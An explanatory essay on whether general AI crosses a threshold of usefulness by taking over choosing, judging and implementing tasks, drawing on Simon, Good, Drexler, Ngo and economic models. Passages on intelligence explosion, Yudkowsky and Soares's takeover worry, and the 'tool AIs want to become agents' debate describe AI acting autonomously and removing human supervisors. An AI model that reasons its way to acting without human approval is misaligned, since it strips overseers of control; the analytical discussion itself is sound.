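# From narrow to general AI as a threshold of usefulness: choosing problems, judging solutions and carrying them out

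## What the argument says, and the work people do around a narrow program

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that handles one kind of task. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, gives the examples of programs that recognise zip codes, detect credit card fraud and filter spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a system that could take on many kinds of task, including kinds its builders did not foresee. Ben Goertzel brought the term into common use with a book in 2005, but researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel writes that people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system if its task or setting changes even a little, whereas humans adapt themselves and apply what they learned for one goal to another.

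Many people expect a general system to be more useful than a narrow one simply because it can do more things. The argument examined here makes a stronger claim, that the kind of usefulness would change along with the amount. It runs as follows:

1. A task-specific program works on one kind of problem, in a form that people have prepared for it.
2. People therefore do three jobs around the program. They select the problem, they judge whether the solution is good enough, and they implement it, which means doing the remaining work and putting the result into effect.
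3. However good the program becomes at its own task, the time and skill of those people limit how much use anyone gets from it.
4. A general system can take on new kinds of problem with little or no preparation. Selecting a problem, judging a solution and implementing it are themselves problems, so a general system could do all three jobs.
5. The people around a general system would then no longer limit its usefulness. The passage from narrow to general AI would be a threshold, a point at which a small gain in ability produces a large change in usefulness.

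Selecting a problem here includes stating it in a form that a person or program can work on. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide the human part of the work differently. They separate noticing that something is worth starting (opportunity judgment) from knowing which action is worth taking (payoff judgment).

### The three jobs around AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. It is among the most useful narrow programs, and people chose the problem, judged the solutions and carried them out.

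Biologists had posed the problem some fifty years earlier. DeepMind took it up after its programs had mastered Atari games and Go. In remarks published by the University of Cambridge, co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled that he felt the techniques were mature enough to move from games to "really meaningful problems". In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) said that a problem suits AI if it has a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function (a number for the program to raise or lower), and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go met these conditions. It has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, its rules determine who has won, and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs by playing against itself. Protein structure met them too, since laboratories had already measured many structures from which a program could learn. People have to decide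 which problems meet these conditions, and a problem with no agreed metric does not, however important it is.

People also set the standard of success at several stages. DeepMind's engineers chose the quantity that the network optimised in training. The public test was CASP, a contest in which structural biologists compare predictions with structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 won the fourteenth round in 2020. Each biologist who looks up a structure must then decide whether the prediction is good enough. AlphaFold helps by giving a confidence estimate for each part of a prediction, but how much confidence is enough depends on what the biologist plans to do with the structure.

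In 2021 DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, opened a free database of predicted structures, and a year later they expanded it to more than 200 million. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used it. The company has an interest in reporting a large figure, but its own account dates the program's lasting impact from when researchers got access to it. A predicted structure is useful only once somebody designs an experiment or a drug around it.

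### What people supply to language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, answers questions on almost any subject, and it might seem to need much less of this help. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argued in February of that year that it does not. He listed seventeen things that people contribute when such a model solves a problem:

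- for the design of the network, the number of layers, the types of layers, the connection patterns, the activation functions, the number of attention heads and the context size (how much text the model can take in at once);
- for the training, the data, the training task, the representation of words as tokens and vectors, the regimen for each layer, the method of optimising parameters, the measures and criteria of progress, the human feedback, and the rules for changing parameters in response to that feedback;
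- for the use of the finished model, the selection of problems to solve, the prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

Roitblat names these items, though he does not group them this way. He contrasts them with the machine's single contribution, which is adjusting parameters by gradient descent (a procedure that changes the network's numbers step by step to reduce its error). He calls the human share "anthropogenic debt" and thinks a system must eliminate that debt before anyone can call it general.

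Most of the seventeen items are decisions that engineers make once, when they build a model. But people have to choose a problem and write a prompt for every new use, and the argument about usefulness is mainly about this recurring work. Roitblat gives an example of how easily observers overlook it. In a 2024 study of medical diagnosis, Goh and colleagues compared a language model working alone with physicians, some of whom could consult the same model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat reads the study as a comparison between a better prompt and worse ones, and attributes the difference in results to the intelligence of the person who wrote the better prompt.

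The list also includes judging, in the progress criteria and the human feedback, but not implementation. Roitblat asks how a system arrives at a solution and verifies it, not what anyone does with the solution afterwards.

### Well-structured problems, ill-structured problems and satisficing

The vocabulary for this preparatory work is older than language models. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, described a well-structured problem by six marks, and said that a problem is well structured to the extent that it has some or all of them:

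1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent the possible moves from one state to another.
4. The solver can represent whatever it may learn about the problem along the way.
5. If the problem involves acting on the physical world, the solver's picture of what each action does is completely accurate.
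6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

In a sudoku, for example, the grid shows the starting state, the rules set which moves are allowed, and anyone can check a finished grid in a minute.

An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features. Simon's main example is designing a house. The client mentions the number of rooms and a budget, which leaves the goal largely open. No list could cover every material and form the architect might consider (Simon mentions camel hides and ice). New requirements emerge during the work. For example, thinking about heating leads the architect to consider the lowest winter temperature and the heat loss through the walls. Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly, so the architect can miss faults such as sticking doors and leaking roofs.

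Simon thought the line between well-structured and ill-structured problems was blurry. Choosing one chess move can be a well-structured problem if "best" means the highest score on some approximate formula. Playing a whole game is closer to designing a house, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. In general, he wrote, problems in the world are ill-structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. DeepMind's staff did much the same preparation with protein structure.

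Simon thought machines could take over the work of putting a problem into shape. The architect in his example alternates between working on a small, well-structured piece of the design and recalling from memory a new requirement or alternative that changes the problem. Simon saw no reason why a program could not do the same. He granted that much of the effort goes into shaping the problem, but he rejected the claim that all the real problem solving happens there. If it did, a person given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem.

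Roitblat uses Simon's distinction but is more pessimistic about current methods, largely because of what psychologists call insight problems. In one such problem, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could try one arrangement after another, of which the full board has more than 12 million. The problem becomes much easier when restated in terms of color. Each domino covers one black square and one red one, but both missing corners are red, which leaves 32 black squares and 30 red ones. So no arrangement will work, and the same reasoning immediately settles the question for a larger board. Roitblat thinks current models can report such restatements when people have already published them, but cannot switch to a new approach that nobody designed into them.

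Satisficing, another of Simon's ideas, is a way of judging solutions. It means accepting the first option that meets a set standard, without searching for the best one. World Wide Words, a site on the history of English, traces the word, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", to a 1956 article. Simon had worked out the idea a year earlier in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Each offer counts as 1 if it reaches the standard, the seller's "aspiration level", and 0 if it falls short. The seller accepts the first offer that counts as 1, and does not need to rank every possible price or estimate what future buyers will pay.

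Stopping at the first option that meets a set standard can shorten a search enormously. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who stops on finding a line that leads to a clearly won position could get by with examining fewer than 100. But the rule works only if someone has set a sensible standard. The seller can't tell from the list of offers that $15,000 is the right figure, because that depends on what the money is for and how soon the seller has to move.

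Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, based a definition of intelligence on this kind of stopping. One component proposes solutions and a critic compares their likely consequences with the goal, and they repeat this until the proposals meet an exit condition, such as a time limit or a level of precision. General systems, he suggests, learn a task until they are good enough for the goal, while specialised programs go on to become efficient. People usually supply both the goal and the exit condition for a task-specific program. To take over the judging, a system would have to set a suitable exit condition for an unfamiliar problem.

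### Generality, capability and autonomy

Generality is the range of problems a system can take on without people adapting it. Capability is how well it does on a given problem. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each step. A system can have any one of these without the other two. The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses the same three properties to sort the risks of AI.

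AlphaFold 2 has only capability. It predicts protein structures extremely well, but it does nothing else and runs only when someone gives it a sequence. The first version of ChatGPT, from November 2022, had only generality. Toner describes it as below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way that earlier systems were not, and it acted only when a user typed something. A crude spam filter has only autonomy. It discards messages all day without anyone's approval, but it has one task and may do it badly.

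Definitions of AGI, such as those Toner has collected, mix the three in different proportions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires all three. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, asks only that a system be general enough to learn new skills efficiently outside its training data.

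Even generality is defined in two ways: Toner goes by the breadth of what ChatGPT could do, and Goertzel by whether a model can handle something truly unlike its training material. Goertzel classed the models of mid-2023 as "closed-scope" because they covered a huge range of tasks, but only of kinds that people had already written about on the internet. The argument about usefulness depends on something closer to Goertzel's sense, because the problems most worth selecting may be ones that nobody has written up. It also depends on autonomy, because a general system that needs a person's approval for every action still works at that person's pace.

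### Four meanings of "threshold"

People often use "AGI" to predict a phase change, a point after which things will be different. Toner advises them to name the milestone they have in mind and explain why it would cause the change. The same advice applies to "threshold", which can mean any of four things here.

- A jump in ability. Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" holds that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from building narrower ones, though he says that the field is far from a consensus on it. Roitblat thinks progress may stall until someone makes a discovery, after which general intelligence may be only a small step away. Test scores from successive systems are the evidence to look at.
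- A jump in the value produced, while ability grows smoothly. A program that speeds up nine steps of a ten-step job still waits for the person who does the tenth, and a modest improvement that covers the tenth could raise output a great deal. The evidence is what people and firms get done with the systems.
- A change in who decides. A laboratory could let a system choose its own problems and approve its own results without any jump in ability or output. Records of who chose and who approved would show it.
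- The start of a feedback loop, in which AI systems improve the systems that come after them. One of the milestones on Toner's list is fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in ability. To detect a loop, researchers would have to find that progress speeds up because of the systems' own contribution.

Each of these claims needs separate evidence. Smoothly rising test scores would be evidence against a jump in ability, but value could still jump. Similarly, a firm might let a system make every decision about its warehouse even if that system contributes nothing to building the next one.

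## Arguments from concept and analogy, and the reply that specialised services would do

Early proponents claimed that general AI would be useful in a new way decades before any system could test the claim. They argued from the meaning of intelligence, or from comparisons with physics and with the human species. They had different kinds of threshold in mind, and some of their arguments do not require one.

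### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
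2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a condition to the last step, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 2 follows easily, because the definition covers every intellectual activity. For the same reason, the machine could choose problems and judge solutions, which people do by thinking. But we can't tell from the definition how useful a machine would be if it surpassed people at many intellectual activities but not all.

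Step 3 is less secure. A machine that can design a better machine may find each improvement harder than the last. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain never reaches two units. If each redesign instead multiplies ability by the same factor greater than one, ability grows without limit. The definition is consistent with both patterns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who takes Good's idea very seriously, examines the returns on using intelligence to increase intelligence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and calls the subject an open problem.

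The economist Robin Hanson was more doubtful. In *Fund UberTool?*, part of a debate with Yudkowsky, he wrote that cycles in which tools improve one another usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had considered a less dramatic outcome. He supposed that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Machines could then tackle the hardest problems of science, while human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He guessed this would happen in 1978.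 In the 1965 paper, in a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he put the odds of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century at better than even.

Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it. Machines below the ceiling would retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though by the standards of gifted people the work would mostly lack inspiration. He thought even these machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. So on Good's account AI could be enormously useful without any explosion. In a note to the same essay he mentioned Mieczysław Choynowski's suggestion that a "problem-putting machine" might be more economical than a problem-solving one. This was an early proposal to have a machine choose problems, but Good did not develop it there.

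### A general system or a general method

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders based a business plan on a similar sequence. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled pitching DeepMind to investors in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." By solving intelligence he meant building AGI. He was drawn to more large scientific questions than he could work on in one lifetime, so he decided to build something that would help experts with all of them.

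Hassabis also recalled the match between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue computer, which took place while he was a student. Kasparov impressed him more than the computer did, because Kasparov could compete with it on about equal terms and could also speak five languages, take part in politics and drive a car. Hassabis concluded that Deep Blue lacked something. This fairly describes the difference in breadth, but it doesn't settle the question of usefulness, because someone who wanted only an analysis of a chess position would not have benefited from Kasparov's other abilities.

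DeepMind's later history complicates the two-step plan. Hassabis says the company started AlphaFold as soon as his team returned from AlphaGo's 2016 match in Seoul, so the second step began long before anyone had finished the first. For Go, DeepMind had trained a network to recognise promising options and used it to guide a search through far too many possibilities to check one by one. Hassabis and his colleagues saw that this method might also work for proteins, and they adapted it. They chose protein folding because Hassabis, who had heard a Cambridge friend talk about it obsessively in the pub, had come to see it as a "root node" problem, one whose solution opens up many others. AlphaFold was a narrow program, although the method and the people who applied it were general.

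In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and said early in 2026 that AI could not yet do it. He proposed testing for this ability by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If Hassabis is right, much of the second step depends on choosing problems. A system that answers questions brilliantly but cannot find good ones would still leave scientists to decide what to work on.

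### Jobs with too little data to learn from

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave a reason in 2020 to doubt that people could cover every important job by building one narrow program after another. He distinguished two ways for AI to do well at many tasks. In the task-based approach, engineers optimise a system for each task separately, much as people had to design specific devices for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system draws on what it learned elsewhere to handle new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo's example of the second was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text. It achieved the best results of its time on many other language tasks without further training for any of them.

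Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot where data are plentiful. He was confident it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and thought it might automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. His case for generality concerns jobs such as running a company. A chief executive sets the strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. How to do each of these well depends on the industry, the firm's size, location and culture, its relations with competitors and governments, and how all of this will change over decades.

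A game-playing program can learn from an enormous number of simulated games, but Ngo thought it virtually impossible to simulate a firm together with the world around it. There are also too few real chief executives to supply the data, since training often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks. He allowed that a "herculean" effort might still train a system directly for the job, but he expected developers to find another way well before then. They could train a system on tasks with plentiful data, such as following instructions in a simulated world, until it had general planning and learning skills. The system could then adapt to the executive's job. People do something similar. Almost nothing in human evolution or childhood resembles running a firm, yet some people become good at it with little further training.

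The jobs Ngo had in mind, which also include those of entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who reshape their fields, consist largely of deciding what to work on. Such decisions are rare, differ greatly from one another and may take years to prove right or wrong, so a program would have little opportunity to learn to make them by repetition. This is a good reason to think that the task-based approach would stall at the jobs that matter most to the usefulness argument. But the shortage of data is also a difficulty for a general system. It might bring broad skills to the job, but its owners would still have only a few slow results from which to assess its strategic judgment.

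Ngo's argument also doesn't require a sudden jump in usefulness. He called the two approaches parts of a spectrum, because people divide up tasks somewhat arbitrarily. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned games by playing against itself and could then face humans, who play differently. One could call this a single task, or say that the program generalised from one task to another. If systems can generalise to different degrees, usefulness might rise gradually with that ability, and a sudden change would need some further cause.

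### Thresholds in physics and in brains

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably." They grant that progress looks smooth by some measures, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, but argue that smooth changes in one quantity can produce abrupt changes in another, as in nuclear fission.

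When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.99 leaves practically none after 1,000 generations, while a factor of 1.01 leaves about 21 million. The physics of each collision is the same in both cases, and a little more uranium can move the factor from just below one to just above it.

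Neutrons can still multiply greatly below the threshold. With a constant factor *k* smaller than 1, each starting neutron leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, counting itself, which is 2 if *k* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. By analogy, AI systems that help to build better AI systems could greatly multiply the work of human researchers while still depending on them.

A chain reaction is a good model only for a process that feeds on its own output, such as AI research done by AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such research as one possible source of a threshold, but they do not estimate its multiplication factor. The model does not fit a system that takes over choosing problems in a hospital, because treating patients better does not improve the system. Usefulness could still jump in the hospital for a different reason, such as no longer having to wait a long time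 for somebody's decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare human brains with chimpanzee brains, which have the same main parts. Humans have no extra "engineering" module that would explain how they reached the moon. The wiring differs somewhat, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. It reached that size in small steps. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a modest increase in the same ingredients once opened an enormous gap in ability, and that this could happen again with AI.

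They admit that nobody knows which change was decisive. It may have been communication, abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that each had to become good enough. They write that an AI model three or four times larger might suffice, or that it might take a new design and a decade of research. Their own figures suggest that size is a poor guide. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4, released four years later, at about 1.8 trillion. That increase equals more than five successive fourfold enlargements. The models became far more useful, but no single enlargement opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

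Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, so it makes sense to prepare early. The uncertainty also makes the claim hard to test, because the threshold could still lie ahead after any period of smooth progress. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will be dangerous if it keeps improving at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly, so their case does not depend on a threshold. A threshold would still matter because it would leave people less time to respond.

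### What one species can support

Hassabis calls the human brain the only existence proof of general intelligence. A single example shows that general intelligence is possible, but not how often it leads to dominance or whether a different kind of system would follow the same path.

The chimpanzee comparison also doesn't match the step from narrow to general AI. Unlike AlphaFold, a chimpanzee doesn't need anyone to prepare its problems. It finds its own food, decides when it has enough, and does the work itself. Humans do the same jobs far better and over a much wider range. So the comparison is between a less capable general animal and a more capable one, and is little evidence of what happens when a machine takes over jobs that people used to do around it.

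Culture makes the human case harder still to interpret. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and the archaeological record shows symbolic thought and complex toolmaking from around 77,000 years ago. Ngo credits the rise of civilisation over the last ten thousand years to cultural learning, in which people learn from others and add to what they know. The brain did not triple in size during that period, so much of what looks like the benefit of general intelligence came from accumulated knowledge. People with the same natural abilities got very different results depending on what earlier generations had left them.

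This could count for or against a threshold in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI systems had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, so gaining this knowledge may not produce the jump it produced in humans. Ngo emphasises that a trained system can be copied with all its skills and knowledge, and that the copies could divide up work and share their discoveries. If they cooperated much better than people do, a group of them might advance quickly without any one copy being much cleverer than a person.

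In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) disputes that general intelligence has proved its value, which he measures by how long a lineage survives. Cyanobacteria have existed for some 2.7 to 3.5 billion years, horseshoe crabs for over 450 million and crocodilians for roughly 250 million, all without general intelligence. He argues that mass extinctions have not favoured cleverer species, and that humans may be the only species whose way of surviving also threatens its existence. He adds that humans tend to measure success by technology and control of the environment, which are the things general intelligence produces.

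Klotz's comparison of ages is not quite fair, because it sets a single species, *Homo sapiens*, against whole groups of related species, and a young species has had no chance to last 450 million years. His objection also doesn't affect most of the usefulness argument, since he separates survival value from instrumental value, meaning usefulness as a means to other ends. He grants that general intelligence has extraordinary instrumental value and calls it a "meta-capability" because it helps its owner acquire other capabilities. But he also argues that a large, flexible brain wastes energy in a stable, predictable environment and that a specialist does better there, which bears directly on the choice between general and narrow systems.

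### Many services in place of one general system

Engineers, unlike evolution, can build a separate specialised system for each job and divide the work among them. K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this into the main rival to the idea of a single general system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing range of services, such as translation, speech recognition or aerospace design. A service is defined by what it does, and one program or a combination of many may provide it.

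The range of services Drexler describes includes "the service of developing new services", which makes it more than a large collection of narrow programs. A fixed collection fails on any problem that none of its programs covers. In Drexler's model, some services would interpret a request, ask for clarification and suggest ways to meet it. Others would build and test a new program, monitor it in use, collect feedback and upgrade it.

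Drexler argued for the possibility of such services with a short deduction. If advances in AI allow people to automate every human task bit by bit, they will also allow people to automate the remaining human work in AI research, since that work consists of human tasks. He cited work from 2017 in which programs searched for better network designs and training procedures. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. The deduction doesn't establish when this would happen and depends entirely on its starting assumption, but people who expect AGI already accept something very like that assumption.

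Translation is Drexler's example of a specialised service with very broad knowledge. A translation program might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, philosophy, history, chemistry and engineering, so developers might train it on an enormous range of texts. It would still take in one text, produce another and stop. Drexler concludes that a system can know a great deal about the world without having broad goals or acting independently.

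Drexler proposes dividing the three jobs among people and services around a narrow program, instead of giving them all to one successor. People would supply concrete goals. Models trained on law, news, fiction and advice columns would help judge solutions by predicting what people approve or disapprove of. Other services would carry out the work. Drexler expects that "senior human decision makers will likely choose to retain their authority" over strategy, because speed matters less in strategy than in tactics, and a system that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options to a person.

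Drexler disagrees with the usefulness argument less than he seems to. If a collection of services can meet new kinds of request with little human preparation, the collection as a whole is general in the sense relevant to the argument. Drexler says that integrated and extensible services would constitute general artificial intelligence, but he denies that the generality must belong to a single agent with its own goals. He also expects automation to advance one task at a time, in which case usefulness may not jump at any particular moment.

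Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explained the idea with a comparison in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. The human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers did better by building the automobile, the crane and the gun separately. The comparison is apt, except that people decide which of the three machines to use and then operate it. If machines replaced those people too, they would need something to coordinate them. Alexander also took Drexler to mean that human researchers would still have to apply the insights of AI research services and build the new systems. In his own text, Drexler goes further and expects AI research to approach full automation.

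Alexander had three doubts about the proposal:

- Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples and seem to require common sense drawn from many fields. Drexler's answer is that a system with broad knowledge and the ability to learn quickly could still be a service.
- Agents might be easier to train than services. For example, developers might let systems compete in a simulated world, and drives like those of an agent might emerge from the competition.
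- Thinking well may require choices about what to look at, what to read and which part of a problem to try first, and these choices are themselves a kind of agency.

Ngo's example of a chief executive raises a related difficulty, because separate services for strategy, hiring and speeches would all need to understand the same firm and the same world. Drexler can reply that each service may have broad knowledge, as the translator does. But if every service needs much the same broad knowledge, developers have a reason to train one broad model and use it for all of them.

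### Whether tools remain tools

Drexler's separation of ability from independent action has a forerunner in a 2012 exchange about "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* opens with his example of Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes but only displays a route for him to follow, change or ignore. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but a tool is then programmed to summarise the calculation for a user, and an agent to carry out the action. He thought people should expect AGI to work as a tool by default, because programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from what follows it.

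In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", a name that emphasises the planning the AI does before it displays anything. A driver can check a few features of a route, but a plan for curing a disease or running a country may have consequences that no summary would reveal. *Tools want to become agents*, a later contribution, considers a user who asks for the best plan that uses only the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

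The essayist Gwern went furthest, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competitive pressure would lead people to replace tools with agents. Gwern gave two reasons, the first of them economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. Removing the supervisor removes that limit. Gwern expected law and the fear of rare disasters to slow the change, but thought the pressure would persist.

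Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance, illustrates the same pressure. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and a person picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and people did little besides prepare openings. But chess programs took over the judging of moves while remaining narrow, because chess has a definite test of success. So the need for a general system arises mainly where no such test exists, as in Herbert Simon's ill-structured problems.

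Gwern's other reason is that agents would think better than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next is selecting small problems within a larger task, and will often learn more from the same effort. Statisticians already know this advantage from medical trials, where a trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need.

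Gwern also offered a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and merely report. The proof assumes, as Gwern says, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps and when it doesn't. It also compares how well systems could perform and leaves out the harm an action could cause, which was the original reason for preferring tools.

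### How the predictions have fared since 2020

General language models have undermined part of almost every position in this debate. In his 2019 review Alexander saw "no reason to write a single AI that both translates languages and plays Go". A reason to combine jobs in one system soon became clear, at least for language tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned to predict text and could then translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each. This favours Ngo's generalisation-based approach over the expectation that developers would build most services separately. Whether a general model also beats a specialised program at the program's own task has to be tested by comparing them directly.

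Drexler was right about other things. Companies sell language models as services, and a model can answer a request and stop, much like his translator. The system of many services he described now often has a broad model at its centre, which interprets the request and passes parts of the work to narrower tools, such as search engines. This arrangement functions much like his service for developing services, though the central model is much broader than a translator.

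Karnofsky correctly expected that a broadly capable system could work as a tool. The first ChatGPT was such a system, general but with almost no autonomy. This is a problem for Gwern's claim that agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from the results of actions) would be the more intelligent systems. GPT-3 learned by predicting a fixed collection of text and did not select that text. Gwern has since replied that the text records the behaviour of people, who are agents, and that learning to imitate agents is itself a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-3 can indeed imitate an agent convincingly. But if this counts as reinforcement learning, so does most learning from human writing, which makes the original prediction difficult to test.

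The economic half of Gwern's prediction has done better. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Aren't AIs just tools?* (*If Anyone Builds It*) that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because customers want this and it makes business sense. The change can be technically small. Karnofsky stressed that programmers can separate calculating a plan from executing it, and so can choose to display the plan. The same separation means that a short program can turn advice into action by passing a model's text to a computer's command line. Drexler has not dismissed the resulting dangers. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

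Developers thus built general models first and gave them more freedom to act later. The value of that freedom depends on how much of the work still needed a person, which varies greatly between jobs.

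## Economic models of removing the last human step

Economists have modelled how much one remaining human step can limit individual workers, firms, economies and AI research. In most of these models, the last human step matters far more than its share of the work, but removing it sharply increases AI's usefulness only under certain conditions.

### A project of 100 hours

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours: 10 to choose the problem, 70 to implement a solution and 20 to check it. A machine then takes over these jobs one after another and does each 100 times as fast.

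| Jobs the machine has taken over | Hours the project takes | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Implementing | 30.7 | 3.3 times |
| Implementing and checking | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| Implementing, checking and choosing | 1.0 | 100 times |

These figures follow Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If the work that takes up a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. When only implementation is sped up, *p* is 0.7 and *s* is 100. Even a machine that implemented solutions instantly would leave 30 hours of human work, so the project could not go more than 3.3 times as fast. The same law applies to Gwern's trading program, whose supervisor took up half the time of each decision.

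Choosing takes only 10 of the original 100 hours, yet speeding it up makes the project about 11 times faster than it was just before, because choosing is the last job the machine takes over. If the machine had taken it over first, the project would still have needed 90.1 hours, making it only 11 percent faster. The large multiple comes from speeding up whichever job people keep longest. Speeding up choosing saves 9.9 hours in both cases, so the gain is very large only if people use those hours to start other projects and have enough worthwhile ones to start.

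The table also makes the change look more sudden than it needs to be. Suppose the machine already implements and checks at full speed and gradually gets faster at choosing. Once it chooses twice as fast as a person, the project runs 17 times as fast as at the start, and once it chooses ten times as fast, 53 times. The rise is steep but continuous. A sudden jump would require a step that people either do or don't do, such as signing off every result during office hours.

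Amdahl's law assumes that the jobs follow one another, that the amount of work stays the same and that fast work is as good as slow work. Real projects can violate all three assumptions. For example, a machine that implements solutions 100 times as fast may produce many more results to check. The law also measures choosing a problem only by the hours it takes, although a good choice can be worth far more than that time.

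### The chance of finding the next improvement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model the value of good choices in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. In their basic model, a worker, such as a product designer, improves something in rounds. At the start of each round, the worker spots an opportunity for improvement with probability γ (gamma), which measures opportunity judgment. If the worker spots one, they act on it and gain *M*, the value of the improvement minus the cost of the effort. Otherwise, they stop.

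Let *V* be the expected value of the whole process. With probability γ the worker gains *M* and is then back at the start, with the same prospects as before. So *V* = γ(*M* + *V*), which gives

*V* = γ*M*/(1 − γ).

*V* equals *M* if γ is 0.5, 9 times *M* if γ is 0.9, and 99 times *M* if γ is 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 improves the worker's chance of spotting an opportunity by only a tenth, but makes the process 11 times as valuable because the worker keeps going much longer.

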